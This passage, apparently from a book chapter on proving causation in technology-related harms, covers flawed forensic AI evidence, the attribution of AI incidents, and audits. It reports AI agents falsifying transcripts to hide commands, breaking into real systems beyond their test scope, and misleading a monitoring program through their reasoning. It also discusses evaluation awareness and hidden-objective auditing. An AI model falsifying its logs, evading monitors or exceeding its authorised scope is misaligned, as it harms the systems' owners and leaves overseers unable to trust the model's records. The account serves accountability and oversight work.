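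In Midland County, Texas, deputies were investigating the murder of a woman found in a roadside field. Cybercheck's report stated, with "97.25 percent accuracy", that the suspect's profile had connected to a wireless printer near the scene on the day her body was found. In Ohio, prosecutors had no direct evidence placing Adarus Black at a fatal drive-by shooting. Mosher told the jury that Cybercheck could place Black's phone within a few feet of the scene with more than 90% accuracy, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*. The jury convicted Black, and the judge sentenced him to life.

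Even a properly tested accuracy figure could not replace the record of the connection. Public databases map where many wireless networks are, but they do not normally show which phones tried to join them. The router's owner or a phone company might have that information. Data brokers sell some phone locations, which would count as open information under the Protocol. If Cybercheck used such data, it could have named the dataset and let the defence check it.

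Cybercheck's reports were also inconsistent. In one Akron murder case, the first report placed the suspect's device at the scene more than two weeks after the shooting, and a second placed it there on the day of the shooting. An investigator with a proper log could have traced the mistake to a typing error or a faulty search.

Courts and prosecutors increasingly refused to rely on Cybercheck. A New York judge excluded one of its analyses because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable, and an Ohio judge excluded another after Mosher would not disclose how the software worked. In April 2024, lawyers for two defendants in Akron demanded the code and accused Mosher of lying under oath about his expertise, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The company declined to comment, citing the court proceedings. According to the database's summary, prosecutors withdrew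 Cybercheck evidence from several cases after defence challenges.

In Colorado, a defence lawyer hired private investigators to check Mosher's background after learning that prosecutors planned to call him as an expert. Prosecutors later dropped the charges and sealed the file, WIRED reports. New York State Police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 complaint that accused Edward Holley of a murder twenty years earlier. In *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, Gomez (2024) found messages showing that an investigator and Mosher knew prosecutors had concerns about the evidence.

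These challenges succeeded largely because defence lawyers had the time and money to investigate a witness. The Protocol's requirements would have ruled out the reports much earlier, because nobody could retrace the search, inspect the source or explain the result. Before making an arrest, a detective could have applied the simplest requirement by asking to see the printer's records.

### Selective footage, biased analysts and missing victims

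Open-source evidence can mislead even when investigators log it carefully. People choose what to film and post, and a clip that begins when a soldier fires may leave out earlier gunfire. Armed groups also publish footage as propaganda. The Protocol tells investigators to save complete files with their surrounding context, look for outside corroboration and report material that helps the accused. These steps let investigators notice a suspicious cut, and footage from another camera may fill the gap, but some events will not have been filmed at all.

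Confirmation bias is a risk because geolocation involves looking for a match. An analyst who already suspects a particular village may notice a matching minaret and overlook the absence of a road that should be there. Search engines can reinforce the bias by tailoring results to earlier searches. The Protocol recommends working with several hypotheses, varying the search terms, engines and browsers, and writing down in advance what would incriminate or exonerate someone. A team could go further by giving the video to a second analyst without revealing the first one's answer, which would avoid the problem fingerprint examiners have when they check a colleague's match.

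Online coverage is also uneven. Women who share a phone with male relatives may not post about sexual violence, and such crimes often happen where nobody is filming. Poor and rural areas produce less footage. Under the Protocol, investigators begin by studying who uses which platforms in the region. They consult people who know the coded language that survivors use, and they state in their reports which groups the material leaves out. These steps reveal gaps in the material but don't fill them. A court can infer very little about how common rape was from forty videos of shelling and none of rape, so investigators still need interviews and medical records.

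The Protocol recommends peer review, but its verification chapter includes no test of how often analysts get a place or time wrong. Researchers could measure this as they do for fingerprint examiners, by giving analysts videos from known locations, including some chosen to resemble somewhere else. Without error rates, judges have to assess each match for themselves. They can at least compare the video with the satellite image, but they could make no such comparison for Cybercheck's 97.25% figure.

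## Establishing which AI system caused an incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company's logs contained more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, enough for staff to reconstruct the order of events and list the credentials (passwords and access keys) the intruder had touched. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

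Attribution means connecting an event to the system, person or organisation responsible. Hugging Face could prove the break-in but not who was behind it, much as investigators in Beirut could map a network of phones before they knew who carried them. Attribution takes more steps than usual with AI systems, and most of the evidence belongs to the companies that might be blamed.

### From the damage to the cause

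Suppose a food wholesaler finds that its customers' orders have been deleted. It suspects an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by itself) that a restaurant chain uses to buy supplies. The wholesaler would have to establish six links.

| Link | What the wholesaler must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | Somebody deleted the orders at 02:14, and a disk fault did not | Its own database log and backups |
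| Account or device | The command came through the restaurant chain's account | Login records, network addresses, a list of who else had the password |
| Session | One particular run of the agent sent the command | The chain's record of its agent's actions, matched by time and content |
| Model version and settings | Which model was running, with which tools and safety filters | The developer's deployment records and a saved copy of the model |
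| Instruction or input | What people had told the agent and what it had read | The full prompt, and the emails and web pages the agent opened |
| Cause | Why that input led to a deletion | Access permissions, design and training records, reruns with one thing changed |

The wholesaler holds the evidence for the first link and some of the second. The restaurant chain and the developer hold nearly everything else.

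Several causes are possible. The developer may have trained the model to finish tasks regardless of obstacles, which is a design problem. An employee of the chain may have told the agent to sabotage a supplier. A technician may have given the agent's account permission to delete orders when it only needed to place them. Or the agent may have deleted orders despite clear instructions not to delete anything, which people often describe as the model's own choice. No court can fine a model, so in this last case responsibility mostly falls on the people who trained it, tested it and gave it access.

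Suppose the wholesaler's records put the first link beyond doubt and each of the other five is 95% certain. If the links are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If each of the five links is 95% certain and their errors are independent, there is almost one chance in four that the accusation is wrong somewhere. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, the wholesaler would need to be about 99% sure of each link. Independence matters less here than one might expect. Confidence in the whole chain would be 75% if the errors never occurred together and 95% if they always did. The higher figure offers little reassurance, because errors would coincide if all five links depended on one log, and that log might be wrong.

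A probability of 77% is enough for a civil claim but should not be enough for a criminal conviction. Some claims also require proof of fewer links. If the restaurant chain is liable for whatever its agent does, the wholesaler may only have to prove the event, the account and the session, and the probability that all three are right is about 90%. A claim against the developer would probably require proof of all six links.

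METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has listed what an investigation of this kind should establish. The Decoder reports that the list includes which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

### How two sets of records identified OpenAI's agents

OpenAI did not recognise its own agents at first. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with one of its cybersecurity tests, but nothing yet suggested that Hugging Face was involved.

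According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service during its own investigation.

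The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name and the storage account are much harder to explain as a coincidence. Two companies also recorded these details separately, before either knew of the other's findings, so a single mistaken log is unlikely to explain the agreement.

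The Record noted that Hugging Face and OpenAI, in their first public accounts, described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. Such disagreements are common early in an investigation, and they are a reason not to settle on a cause from the first announcement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though intent matters much less in a claim for compensation for carelessness than in a prosecution.

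### What outside investigators could check at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

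The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned whether the data was complete, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 from a broader search, including some repeats. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and searched the larger set for the action that had written each one. From this, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Any tribunal could ask for a check like this, because it compares two records of the same events and doesn't rely on the company's assurance that it has handed everything over.

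Agents had worked out how to make a transcript display one command while they ran another, and METR found such false entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the examples were small and easy to spot, and the investigators found no case of an agent successfully deleting its records afterwards. But they acknowledged that successful tampering might leave nothing in the transcript to find. An append-only log would expose later changes, but it could not correct an entry that was false when the agent made it. To correct such an entry, the operator needs a second record from a part of the system that the agent cannot reach, such as the network equipment.

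The investigators also depended on the company in ways that affect how much weight their findings deserve. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and dates, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the report discloses every removal that was important to its conclusions. One of the disclosed removals concerned how the main model was trained and used, which bears directly on the cause. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted that model, so the investigators could not rerun it to see what it would have done under other conditions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

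### Blaming the right agent automatically

As METR says, the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time available, so it gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. A court would not let a suspect's close colleague summarise the evidence unsupervised. One copy missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR found no sign that they had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed.

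In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested how well language models could identify which AI agent caused a task to fail, and at which step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have let the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

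Later methods did better. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a model propose a correction to a suspect step and then predict whether the task would have succeeded with that correction. On the Who&When logs, this method found the right step in about 47% of cases from automatically built systems and about 29% of the harder cases from systems designed by people. AgenTracer, another 2025 project, trained a small model on runs in which the researchers had planted the fault, and that model outperformed much larger general models.

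Those studies used models that are now out of date, and current ones probably score higher. But METR's experience in August 2026 suggests that current models still make serious errors on long and complicated records. The benchmark also covers only ordinary failures, such as an agent misreading a file, and doesn't include agents that falsify their logs. For now, an investigator can use such automated results as leads when deciding which of a million lines to read first.

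### Anthropic's incidents and who held the logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found a fourth in August. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported. A developer's confirmation largely settles whose model was involved, but outsiders can examine the later links only if the developer also releases records.

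In Anthropic's case, the victims could contribute very little. The two organisations it reached in July had not noticed the activity. Without the company's logs, there might never have been an accusation to investigate.

The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed some that had internet access. Staff found these while collecting transcripts for METR, and the fourth incident was among them. In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An automatic filter checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

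That is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but it is weak evidence that there were no other incidents. By the formula for error-free trials, finding all four known cases is consistent with missing up to about 53% of such cases. The four were also not a fair test, because the people who designed the second search already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic could learn more by hiding some invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

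The middle links are well documented. Each incident belongs to identified test runs and a named model: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model, or an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts stated there was no internet access and did not limit where the model could look for the secret it had to find. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests.

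Responsibility for the connection is less clear. In July, Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two firms and said it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible. That is a sensible way to fix a process, but it does not determine how a court would divide the blame. A judge would want the contract, the messages about network access, the configuration records and the results of Irregular's own investigation.

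### Why Anthropic changed its account of the cause

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning, and the company took this as a sign that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that claim and said it should not have relied solely on what the model said about its beliefs.

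In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic ran several experiments to find out why the model had continued.

- It showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. They said that 79% of the pieces probably did. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged this for about 1%.
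- It restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%.
- It added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.
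- It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped.

The first result is less striking than it looks, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original model was only commenting as it worked. The other three are better evidence because each came from changing one thing and checking whether the behaviour changed, as the expert could do with the housing benefit claim. They suggest that a mistaken belief was not the main reason the model continued, and that clearer instructions might have stopped it.

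Anthropic describes the limits of each experimental method. The reruns began partway through a transcript, so the model was continuing conduct already under way. In longer reruns, another Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems. Language models classified most of the results, and staff could check only some of them by hand. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than the reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence. For a tribunal, it seems better to trust the reruns more, because they do not depend on the model's description of itself, which in this case had already misled its developer.

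The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs. In a test on the Mythos 5 transcript, the program flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anyone who uses software to review an agent's log should therefore run it both with and without the agent's reasoning.

Reruns also changed the interpretation of another incident. The internal research model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a cautiously encouraging sign. But when staff restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually continued attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. Because the same model might act differently in the same position, a tribunal should be slow to infer its general tendencies from the log of a single run.

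Anthropic also looked for the cause in training. It found no single root cause, but one decision probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks a task. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a lawsuit, that admission might help the other side more than all the experiments, because it identifies a choice that people made.

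A court could also find Anthropic careless without deciding what the model believed, because ordinary documents and witnesses can prove that somebody omitted a precaution. In July the company acknowledged that checking the internet connection before the tests, watching the logs as they ran, or reviewing the logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

### What outsiders can verify about Claude

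Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read what the model wrote and check the company's interpretation. In July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. METR has an agreement to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, which is broader access than the investigators had at OpenAI.

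The assessment needed two corrections soon after publication. Anthropic had written that PyPI removed the package after about 90 minutes, when it took less than an hour, and that the internal model had entered several neighbouring systems, when it had entered only one. Neither error changes the conclusions. Both concern the first link, the event. PyPI and the affected companies may have their own records of the event, but nobody outside Anthropic has comparable records of the model's training.

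In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain what happened. Because the institute ran the tests, there should also be logs that Anthropic did not create.

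### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the office did so after deciding that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use.

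The Commission is also looking into an earlier event, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website in May. In September, a spokesman said that OpenAI had sent an incident report (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026).

By 6 December the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had reached any EU-based organisations. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

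Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI's main research model was never intended for release, while GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market, so the exemption could protect the company only for the research model. The Commission might then have to establish which of the two took a particular action, and METR's overall split of 95% to 5% would not prove that.

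### Benavides v. Tesla and the missing crash data

A manufacturer's control of the records had already mattered in an American trial. In 2019 a Tesla Model S drove off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had taken his eyes off the road to look for a dropped phone. Everyone knew which car and driver were involved, so the two sides argued mostly about the cause.

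Tesla said it could not find data from the car that could help show what Autopilot had detected before the crash. The families' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. He found the key data within minutes in a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer, according to the Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. He used it to make a video of what he says the system registered, which showed Autopilot plotting a path straight through the parked vehicle, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. He did not testify, but the data became important evidence.

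The families accused Tesla of hiding or losing the data. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there. The difference mattered less to the families than it might seem, since an honest mistake would also have kept the data from the jury.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the two main complaints about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the verdict. Condon (2025),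 in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, reports Tesla's objection that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The split verdict is a useful model for AI incidents because it lets a court find both misuse and bad design in the same event. The data recovery is harder to repeat. The families could look for another copy because the car's computer had survived the crash. When a model runs in a data centre, there is no computer at the scene to examine, and if the developer cannot find its records, an outside hacker will not be able to find them either.

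### Laws that require records and reports

Several recent laws deal with this problem, either by making companies create evidence or by making them hand it over.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months, and reports of serious incidents | Originally August 2026; under a deal reached in May 2026, December 2027 or August 2028 |
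| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Records and reports of serious incidents | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Disclosure of evidence in court, with presumptions against the producer | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

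High-risk systems under the AI Act, which include many used in recruitment, policing and education, must record events automatically while they run so that people can trace what happened. The Act leaves much of the detail open, so a log could record every decision without including the full prompt. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence of the cause, which a hurried update could destroy.

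Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved. The five days therefore start only after some attribution has taken place, so a company that monitors its agents badly may learn of an incident late and still report it on time.

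SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the published accounts of the summer's incidents describe none. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that the falsified transcripts at OpenAI qualify. The public might not find out, because California's public records law does not cover these reports.

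The revised Product Liability Directive comes closest to addressing the problem in *Benavides*. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the producer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume whichever of these she shows to be likely. She can establish that difficulty without explaining how the AI works. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions.

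This would help someone injured by an AI product much more than it would have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, and the product must be on the market. They can claim for death or injury, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the producer has. If a company tells the court that it has no crash data, as Tesla did, the claimant must still persuade the judge that the data exists before the failure to produce it can count against the company.

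## When an AI audit can count as proof

A claimant who cannot obtain a developer's records may have to rely on an auditor who has seen some of them. An AI audit assesses an AI system or its developer against stated expectations, to hold someone to account. A regulator might use an audit to show that a company broke the law, and the company might respond with another to show that it took care.

Suppose an auditor examines the interpreters' voice matcher and the company that supplies it. Her report could support three quite different claims:

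- The program did a specific wrong, because it flagged this candidate although both recordings were of her voice.
- The supplier broke a duty, because it had promised in its contract to test the program on every common accent and did not.
- The program is safe enough to use in exams.

To prove the first claim, the auditor has to reconstruct one event. For the second, she needs the contract and the test records, and might finish in an afternoon. The third is the hardest to prove because it covers every future candidate and condition, such as a different headset or a cold, including combinations that nobody has tried. Evidence for one claim may also be useless for another, since a supplier that promised very little can keep all its promises and still sell a bad program.

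An audit has one advantage over the score of 41. A person wrote it, so a lawyer can ask the auditor what she examined and what she could not see. An American judge would normally treat her conclusion as expert opinion and apply Rule 702 to her methods.

### Whether a model trained on a particular book

A novelist who suspects that a company trained its language model on her book is trying to prove that a specific event happened. Whether the training was unlawful is a separate question. Some researchers have suggested using membership inference, a test that is meant to determine from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Models usually predict a text better if they trained on it, so the test measures how well the model predicts her novel and gives a positive result if the predictions are unusually good.

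To decide what counts as unusually good, she needs comparison texts that the model did not train on. Novels published after the developer finished collecting its data are an obvious choice. Suppose the test gives a positive result for 80% of the novels that the model trained on and 5% of these newer ones. A positive result then seems to have a likelihood ratio of 16.

But her novel came out in 2015. Reviews, summaries and quotations of it have circulated online for years, so the model might predict its text fairly well without having been trained on the book itself. If the test gives a positive result for 40% of older novels that were not in the training data, the likelihood ratio is only 2. She cannot measure this rate, because she has no set of older novels that she knows the developer left out of the training data.

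In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Jie Zhang and colleagues argue that this flaw is fundamental. Measuring the test's false positive rate would require running it on a model trained without this particular book, and retraining a large model is far too expensive. Earlier experiments had suggested that many published tests were detecting something other than whether a text was in the training data. Debeshee Das, Zhang and Florian Tramèr built simple programs that examined features of the texts, such as the dates mentioned in them, without consulting the model. These programs beat the published tests on several standard benchmarks. Michael Duan and colleagues found that most tests did barely better than guessing when the texts inside and outside the training data came from the same source and period.

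Zhang and colleagues propose two kinds of proof that avoid the problem. For the first, the novelist must act before publication. She generates 1,000 random strings of words, picks one by lottery, hides it in the e-book and keeps the other 999 secret. Once the model is out, she measures how well it predicts each string. If the developer never trained on her book, the published string is no different from the rest, so its chance of ranking among the best k of N strings is

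k ÷ N

and its chance of coming first is 1 in 1,000. She knows the false positive rate because her own lottery created it. She should also get a trusted timestamp for a hash of the full list and her choice, or the developer could accuse her of choosing the winner afterwards. The method can easily miss a real case, since a developer may filter out odd strings or the model may not remember something it saw once.

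The second kind of proof is a long, distinctive passage that the model has been made to reproduce word for word. A match of several hundred words is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though the model may have learned a famous passage from other texts that quote it.

Other researchers have tried to find better comparison texts. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2024) combine weak signals from many passages and compare an author's published work with her unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that drafts differ from finished prose, so the test could detect the editing. In 2025 Bihe Zhao, Maini and colleagues responded by generating artificial comparison texts and correcting for how they differ from real writing. The method gave few false positives in their experiments. A court would still need evidence that the correction works for the book in the case, so the lottery seems the better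 proof for an author who planned ahead.

For everyone else, the developer's own records are better evidence than any of these tests. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, evidence from inside Anthropic showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

### Five DNA audits and a lenient standard

Courts also receive audits as proof that someone followed a recognised standard. The closest study of what such proof is worth comes from forensic DNA, where Jin and colleagues examined ASB 018, a 2020 American standard for laboratories that validate probabilistic genotyping software before using it in casework. They treat these validation studies as audits, although each laboratory is partly checking its own work.

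The researchers found five reports on STRmix in a public repository, totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's laboratory and the others from Colorado, Palm Beach County and the Maryland State Police. The researchers listed every "shall" requirement for laboratories in the standard, read each one as leniently as its wording allowed, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. They then compared the reports with the goals described in the standard and its factsheet. All five reports could pass as compliant but fell well short of those goals.

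The wording of the standard explains much of the gap.

| Wording in ASB 018 | What it let laboratories do |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and error rates | Report results without first deciding what would be acceptable. Maryland's false positive rate reached 1.3% in some tests and its false negative rate reached 16%, yet the report concluded that the software performed "as expected". |
| "Consider" the effect of miscounting contributors | Check whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down, without measuring how often it becomes misleading. |
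| Perform "sufficient" studies | Choose any sample size. Maryland tested how much repeated runs vary on a single four-person mixture, while New York's later study used eight mixtures. |
| "The laboratory shall validate" the system | Leave some or all of the work to the developer. Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that ESR, the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, had submitted the summary and data. |

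The most serious omission was the analyst who tells the program how many people contributed to a sample, because the standard defines the system as software, with or without hardware. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the true number, which no analyst knows in a real case. New York's later study used estimates from analysts, who undercounted the contributors in 25 of the 40 five-person samples. The laboratory also wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct some of the software's misses, but it ran no experiment to test this.

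None of the five reports used the failures it recorded to rule out any type of DNA sample. New York's earlier report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, judges could exclude results because the samples lay outside the laboratory's validated range, but a judge cannot apply such a limit if the laboratory never set one.

The study has limits. Three of the reports are older than the standard and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance, so the finding is about what the standard permits. A strict inspector might have failed some of the reports. Two of the researchers, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as experts in DNA cases, as Krane did for the defence in *Ortiz*. Five reports is a very small sample for such a widely used program, but STRmix's developers supply a reporting template, so other reports are more likely to share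 the same gaps.

Compliance with standards has already helped prosecutors. According to Jin and colleagues, the court in *United States v. Anderson* found that a DNA program complied with ASB 018 and another set of guidelines, and held that this factor "weighs in favor of admissibility". The judge was applying *Daubert*, under which courts consider whether standards control how people use a technique. But a standard controls very little if nobody can fail it. A judge could test this by asking the laboratory which result would have led it to restrict or reject the software.

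### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law allows it to keep using the tool whatever the ratios are.

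Such an audit can prove that the employer met this duty. It is much weaker evidence that the tool is fair or useful. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1, and the law does not require audits to cover age or disability. In 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software had discriminated against them, and even a perfect New York audit would not have rebutted that claim.

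Outsiders have trouble checking whether employers have met even the duty to publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer without a report may have broken the law, but it may also not use an AI hiring tool, or have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, which leaves employers a lot of discretion. Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people working on these audits and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. They also wanted the law to define more clearly who counts as independent.

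In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller checked the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

### What a clean audit proves

The city's review shows why an audit that finds nothing wrong is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a fault. Let p be the probability of a serious fault before the audit and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

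p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 20%.

| Chance that the audit would find the fault | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 0% | 20% |

If an auditor finds no faults but doesn't state how often her tests detect faults that are present, a tribunal can't tell whether her report should change its view. Running more tests may not help, because ten thousand tests that all miss the same kind of fault provide no more evidence about that fault than one of them does. The error bound for fault-free trials also applies only to the conditions tested.

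The best way to estimate an audit's detection rate is to plant faults and see how many the audit finds. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. A test of one model with one planted objective cannot establish a general detection rate, but it suggests that a clean result should count for more when the auditors had more access.

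Audits have also missed real faults. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one of its four cybersecurity incidents. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, or become harder to monitor. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 but did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour.

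### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page case for the third kind of claim. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company had previously rated this risk "very low". It adds that Anthropic revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing that it had missed a gap in a safety classifier for eleven months.

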